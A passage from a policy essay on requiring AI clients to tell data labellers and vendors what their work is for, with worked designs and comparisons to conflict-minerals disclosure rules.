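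SB 53 is the narrowest. It covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at the companies that train the most powerful models. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These provisions don't protect ordinary engineers at those companies or labellers at vendors. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and subcontractors.

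Of the three, the EU directive is the only law in force that explicitly covers suppliers' staff. It protects people who report to their own organisation or to the authorities and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act. Companies can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove this protection.

The directive covers only people who report a breach. Suppose a labeller notices that thousands of faces come from people's social media pages. The AI Act forbids building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, so the labeller may have something to report without knowing the client. But if only the purpose is suspicious, a labeller who doesn't know it has nothing to report. Objecting to a lawful military contract doesn't count, as under the US defence law, and the directive leaves national security to the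 member states. A European authority could also do little for a freelancer in Kenya who stopped getting tasks after reporting a breach.

The proposed US act would help independent contractors, who make up much of the data workforce, and would override agreements that waive its protections. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on a survey of 160 American data workers, calls for workers to be able to act collectively without fear of breaking restrictive confidentiality agreements. Among those surveyed, 54 per cent were concerned about AI's use in surveillance and 47 per cent about its use to suppress free speech. The survey does not show how many would report a client or refuse a task, but it suggests that many would care what their work was for if they were told.

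### Voluntary codes

Companies could go further than the law requires, and several codes deal specifically with data work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, has published guidelines for clients that buy data labelling. The five main recommendations are to pay at least a living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions, and set up regular ways to communicate. A client could follow all five without revealing what the finished system will do.

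Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. None of the five criteria is about the client or the end use, though workers who negotiated with a platform might well ask about both. Publishing the scores puts some pressure on platforms, but a high score isn't evidence that workers know what they are building.

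Large companies use supplier codes to tell their suppliers how to behave. Many technology companies use or adapt the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group, which covers wages, hours, safety, the environment and ethics. The code asks suppliers to protect whistleblowers and to give workers written terms in a language they understand. The client writes or chooses the code that the supplier has to obey, which may be why these codes generally do not require the client to explain itself. They also commonly require suppliers to protect confidential information, which could include the client's name.

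In 2014, a group of Mechanical Turk workers sought more disclosure by writing guidelines in which they asked academics who post tasks there to identify themselves. The guidelines may partly explain why academic studies were among the few tasks where Figure Eight's former workers remembered learning who the client was, though university ethics rules are probably a bigger reason.

*Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, a 2018 ILO report by Janine Berg and colleagues, listed 18 criteria for fairer online microwork. One was that workers should know who their customers are and what the work is for, a rule that is missing from the ILO's Convention. The criteria were recommendations, and no platform had to adopt them.

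## What could a duty to disclose the end use require?

Data workers have asked for fairly modest changes. Kauffman, who stopped working for GeoHIVE after the border task, proposes a tick box that would let workers opt out of projects that build weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already choose which tasks to show workers by asking what devices they own and what music they like. Kauffman argues that if a worker can miss a task for not owning an iPhone, a worker should also be able to refuse these projects. The box would not reveal the client's name, and Kauffman accepts that some work is classified.

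Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, wants companies to say who the work is for and what its purpose is. She told reporters on the Appen investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center that workers may otherwise find out too late that a project endangered other people or went against their own morals or culture, and then keep blaming themselves. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told Dias that all workers should know whom they work for and how much profit their work generates. This is partly an argument about pay, because a labeller who knows the client is a very rich company can ask for more.

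The Communications Workers of America, the union that surveyed American data workers, wants looser confidentiality agreements. It also wants workers to know how long a project will last and how much more the client pays than they receive, and it wants technology companies to share legal responsibility with their subcontractors. It does not ask for disclosure of the end use, although one worker in its report who had labelled satellite images asked, "what are those used for?"

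New York's Fashion Workers Act already makes companies explain a purpose to the person contributing. According to the newsletter *Artificial intelligence from a union perspective*, management agencies have needed a fashion model's separate written consent since June 2025 before they can obtain the right to make a digital replica of the model. The consent must set out the replica's scope, purpose and duration, and the model's pay. The law protects people's own likeness, so a similar rule would suit someone who records their voice for a dataset better than someone who draws boxes around lorries in images.

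### Who learns what, and when

Workers who know a client's name can look the company up or use its complaints procedure. But the name NTechLab meant little to many Toloka workers, who would have learned much more from the words "police surveillance". Disclosing known risks matters most for firms with technical knowledge. For example, a firm fine-tuning a model that confuses ambulances with lorries needs to know whether a mistake could kill somebody.

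Who receives the information also matters. A worker can refuse the work or warn others, a vendor can turn down the whole contract, and a regulator can punish a lie. But a regulator has no reason to stop a lawful military project, so telling only the regulator would not help a worker who objects to one.

Workers need the information before they spend time on a project. In the union's survey, 53 per cent said they were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for jobs. A notice on the first task page would therefore come too late for many workers.

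If the use changes while the work continues, the client can issue a new notice. If it changes after the workers have delivered the data, the law could require the client to tell them, to ask for their consent again, or to keep the data within the original category of use. The last rule is the easiest to write into a contract, but it would block harmless reuse, such as using a hospital's speech data in a car.

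Somebody must also be able to check the statements. Labour inspectors could compare a notice with the client's contract, and workers could report tasks that don't match it. If the notice was false, the state could fine whoever wrote it and, at almost no cost, release the workers from their confidentiality agreements for that project. A vendor that unknowingly passed on a client's lie should be punished only if it ignored warning signs, which is roughly the rule for suppliers under export control.

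### Four designs

When the end use is hidden, contributors can't refuse the work or raise an alarm, the client may be beyond legal reach, and injured people can't trace who contributed. No single design for a disclosure duty closes all three of these gaps in accountability.

| Design | Who learns the end use | Gap it mainly closes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category notice with a right to decline | Workers, in broad terms | Contributors can't refuse or raise an alarm | Some uses are undecided, and some workers can't afford to decline |
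| End-use statements passed between firms | Vendors and other suppliers | The client is beyond reach, if a nearer firm signed the statement | Workers may still learn nothing |
| Confidential filing | A regulator or trusted third party | Injured people can't trace contributors | Everything depends on the regulator |
| Strict liability on the integrator, with no notice | Nobody new | The client is beyond reach, if the integrator is not | Contributors still can't refuse |

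### A notice for the Maven labellers

For the aerial images that Google sent to Figure Eight in 2017, a category notice might have read:

A duty to disclose the end use could require giving image labellers a notice like this: "Your labels will train military and intelligence software that helps analysts study buildings, vehicles and people in aerial images. The client does not rule out using it to help choose targets. The client is a government defence department, which has withheld its name. It may reuse your labels, but only for military or intelligence work. You may decline this work or stop at any time without losing access to other tasks, and you will receive full pay for every image you have finished. If you think this notice is false, you may tell the labour inspectorate, whatever your confidentiality agreement says."

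The notice suits this case because the Pentagon had chosen the purpose before the work began and Google knew what it was. Google would have had to write the notice or give Figure Eight the facts to write it. Workers who objected could have left on the first day, and the notice would not have told anyone where the images came from.

However, disclosure would have shown a foreign intelligence service which tasks to study. A client that can't accept this risk could use staff with security clearances, who already know they do government work. If the word "military" alone would give away a secret, the task is too sensitive for a platform that anyone can join.

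Legislators would probably exempt national security, as the EU did in the AI Act. A complete exemption would leave out many of the uses that workers most want to know about. A better rule would let military clients withhold their names but still require the category of use, since the Pentagon already writes unclassified descriptions of nearly all its secret contracts. The same compromise would protect most trade secrets. For example, a company developing unannounced smart glasses could disclose only "consumer electronics".

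Many workers would click past even a short notice, because they are paid by the task and reading takes time. Kauffman's box largely avoids this problem, since a worker ticks it once and the platform then sorts the tasks. But the platform would have a list of everyone who objects to military work, and those workers could not tell whether the platform was also withholding other tasks from them. The law could forbid platforms from showing the list to clients and require platforms to tell workers how many tasks they had removed because of the box.

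The more serious objection is that many workers can't afford to say no. The best evidence comes from consent forms for violent or otherwise disturbing material. Employers had asked 70 per cent of the workers in the union's survey to sign one. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One worker for the outsourcing firm Telus feared that opting out would mean no tasks at all. Another, at GlobalLogic, "felt forced" to sign. A form meant to protect workers can therefore protect their employer, who can later say that the workers agreed.

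Workers also lose money by declining a task when no other is available. Only 30 per cent of the workers surveyed received pay while they had no tasks. SOMO notes that crowdwork clients pay only for results they approve, so the notice's promise of full pay would have to bind the client as well as the platform. Even with these protections, a refugee in Kakuma might take the work because there was no other, but would at least know the risks from the notice.

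### A speech dataset sold years later

Suppose a vendor pays Somali speakers to record and transcribe conversations for its catalogue of datasets. It has no buyer yet, so the honest notice would be "Purpose: undecided. We may sell this data to any lawful buyer, including armed forces and police." This is vague, but it would let someone who feared helping a foreign army decline the work.

In 2031 the vendor sells the dataset to an air force. By then most of the workers have left the platform, and many of their email addresses no longer work. Those the vendor can still reach can't undo their work. If any one worker could block the sale, few companies would build datasets to sell later. The vendor could remove the recordings of people who object if it had kept a record of who made each file. But once the air force has trained a model on a recording, deleting it does not remove what the model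 learned from it.

Asking workers at the start would work better. The vendor could let each worker choose between "civilian uses only" and "any lawful use", label each file with its contributor's choice and sell two versions of the dataset. If 100 of the 500 workers chose "civilian uses only" and everyone had contributed equally, the air force would get a dataset one-fifth smaller. This system would fail if a buyer merged the files with others and lost the labels, or if a company that claimed to make voice assistants was really buying for an army.

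Disclosure is harder still for general-purpose models, because a person who rates a chatbot's replies is helping to improve a model that the developer may sell to both shops and armies. If Kauffman's box covered every such model, a worker who ticked it might lose all work for OpenAI, Google and xAI, because all three supply the Pentagon. The notice should therefore distinguish between work specifically for a military system and work on a general model that also has military customers, and workers should be able to decline either separately.

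A developer can't predict every use of its model, but it can list the kinds of customer it already has and the uses its terms forbid, and it could update that list once a year. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, but it knew that the Pentagon was a customer and could have told data workers this.

### Statements passed from firm to firm

The second design is based on the end-use statement from export control. The client would sign a statement of the end use, and a flow-down clause would require each firm to repeat it in its subcontracts. A vendor would then know enough to turn down the work. If the statement proved false and the client was beyond a court's reach, the court might still be able to reach an integrator that had signed it.

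The client should have a duty to tell its suppliers the end use, because many vendors lack the leverage to demand this information. According to Dias, SOMO found cases where a single technology company accounted for 48 per cent of a data work firm's profits. A vendor that depends so heavily on one customer will be reluctant to delay an order by asking questions. Workers would not see the client's statement unless the law also required the vendor to show it to them.

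### What conflict minerals disclosure cost and changed

The United States has already tried making companies question one another along a supply chain, for four minerals that have helped to finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, wrote a disclosure rule. Since 2014, companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold have had to ask whether the minerals came from Congo or a neighbouring country. If they have reason to think so, they must investigate the source and report on it. An end-use duty would cover where work is going rather than where a material came from, but it would also depend on firms passing on what they know.

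Manufacturers estimated the cost at $9 billion to $16 billion. Tulane University thought that was too high and estimated $7.93 billion for the companies that had to file and their direct suppliers. The SEC expected $3 billion to $4 billion in the first year, a figure that Schwartz and Nelson (2019) call baseless.

After filing began, another Tulane study found that the companies had spent $709.7 million, or about $546,000 each. JD Supra, a legal news site, gives this total for the first year of filing, while Posner (2015) gives it for the second and adds that the work took six million hours. The total seems to leave out suppliers' spending, so the forecasts were probably less wrong than they look. Thomas (2017), in *Costs of Conflict Minerals Compliance (1 of 3)*, attributes most of the saving to tools the industry developed.

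Companies learned less than Congress had hoped. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 97 per cent of companies made the initial inquiry and 63 per cent reached a preliminary answer about origin, up 14 percentage points since 2015. But of those that investigated fully, 62 per cent could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Only 15 per cent could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these companies said the minerals had not.

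About 43 per cent of companies complained that some of their suppliers' answers were incomplete or wrong. Enforcement was also weak. In 2014 an appeals court held that forcing companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. The SEC's staff then said that companies needed an independent audit only if they chose to call their products conflict free, and just seven companies submitted one in 2023. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the full investigation, and according to Mondaq this position still applies to the 2026 filings. A US law on end-use notices could face a similar challenge, and would be safer if it required plain facts, such as "the client is an army", instead of a moral label.

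GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. According to GAO's summary, *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016, possibly because miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in areas with an average number of gold mines.

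*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* is more favourable. It found that after the law took effect, demand for products from certified smelters rose, and conflict in the covered countries' mining regions fell relative to other regions. Within eastern Congo, conflict fell in areas with many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but rose in areas with many gold mines. The studies disagree about the overall effect but largely agree about gold. Gold is easy to melt down and smuggle, and most of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule does not cover. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and experts told GAO they would not expect one disclosure rule to end a conflict with so many causes.

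In June 2026, two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. Their letter says the rule drove firms out of central Africa and quotes an official from the region who called the result an "Africa-free" market. It also says companies have spent $709 million trying to comply, but doesn't mention that this is an estimate for a single year. A repeal bill, the U.S. Congress's *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026), had already reached the full House in March.

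Repealing a disclosure duty might not undo all its effects. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) finds that the mineral trade stayed inflexible after the government relaxed the rule, until a surge in demand in 2019 forced buyers to diversify. It concludes that such rules can create monopolistic bottlenecks. An end-use duty could do the same if only the largest data vendors could manage the paperwork.

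An end-use duty should be much cheaper to meet at first, because a client already knows why it ordered the labels, whereas a manufacturer had to trace its tin back through several firms. Costs would rise if somebody resold the data or mixed them with other data, because data files, like gold, are harder to trace than tin. The greater danger is that clients would avoid places where disclosure might embarrass them, as some mineral buyers did. Kenyan labellers, whom the rule is meant to help, would then lose work.

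### Filing with a regulator

Under the third design, the client would tell a regulator or trusted third party what the system is for and which vendors worked on it. Workers and vendors would learn only the category of use, or nothing. Audit programmes in the minerals trade offer a model. Smelters regard the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive, so some programmes tell manufacturers only whether a smelter's sources are high-risk or low-risk, and others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit.

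GAO calls smelters a "choke point" because relatively few of them process the world's supply. Data vendors may play a similar role in AI. Inspectors could visit the 30 or more vendors SOMO counted far more easily than they could question hundreds of thousands of workers. They would need a budget and a legal duty to inspect, because the seven audits filed in 2023 suggest few companies will pay for checks they can avoid.

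This design would most help people harmed by an AI system. Someone misidentified by a face recognition system could ask a court to open the file to find out who supplied the training data, instead of hoping for a leak like Flock's. The design also suits classified work and trade secrets better than a public notice does, though a central record of who builds which military system would attract spies.

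But it leaves contributors dependent on officials. If the client is a security service that jails journalists' sources, the regulator may answer to the same government. A partial remedy would be to let any worker ask the regulator whether a notice was true and get a yes or no.

### Liability without notice

The last design requires no disclosure. The integrator would pay for the harm its system caused, whatever it knew about the client's plans. Injured people would have one firm to sue and would not need to trace a labeller in Nairobi or a client in another country. This liability would give the integrator good reason to question its customers and turn some away.

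Legislators would have to go well beyond today's product liability, which requires a defect. They could list particular harms, such as unlawful detention or an unlawful killing, and make the integrator liable for them even if the system worked perfectly. They would probably need to require insurance as well, since one large claim could bankrupt a small integrator. A government agency that assembled the system itself might be immune from suit.

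Liability alone would be the simplest design for upstream suppliers and the least useful to workers with objections. It would compensate people only after the harm, and only for uses that break the law. A Figure Eight labeller who opposed all military work would still not have known about Project Maven. Legislators could combine liability with a category notice, which would help people decide whether to contribute, while liability would help those injured by the finished system.

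### Clients that go elsewhere

Clients could avoid any of these duties by moving the work elsewhere, and they can do so quickly. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. The paper doesn't link this to disclosure rules, but a company that can leave so abruptly for other reasons could also leave to avoid disclosing the end use.

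A country with a large market could make this less attractive by applying the duty to every company that is based there or sells AI there, wherever its data workers live. Tighanimine and colleagues show that a law can apply even when the workers live abroad. They helped content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria use the EU's data protection law to request the personal data that their outsourcing companies held. In four cases, the workers obtained documents they had never received, such as employment contracts and confidentiality agreements. The researchers argue that the workers could use the law because the companies' data processing involved transfers to Europe.

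The documents were about the workers themselves, so the same method would not normally reveal what a client was building. An end-use duty would need its own legal basis. Workers would also need a simple way to use it, because a labeller in Nairobi is unlikely to have researchers to help with the request.

Even a rule with that reach would miss a Chinese company that hires Kenyans through WhatsApp and sells nothing in Europe or the United States. Kenya could require a notice for all data work done in the country and fine the intermediaries who recruit for such clients. But they are hard to find, and the client could start recruiting in another country the next day.
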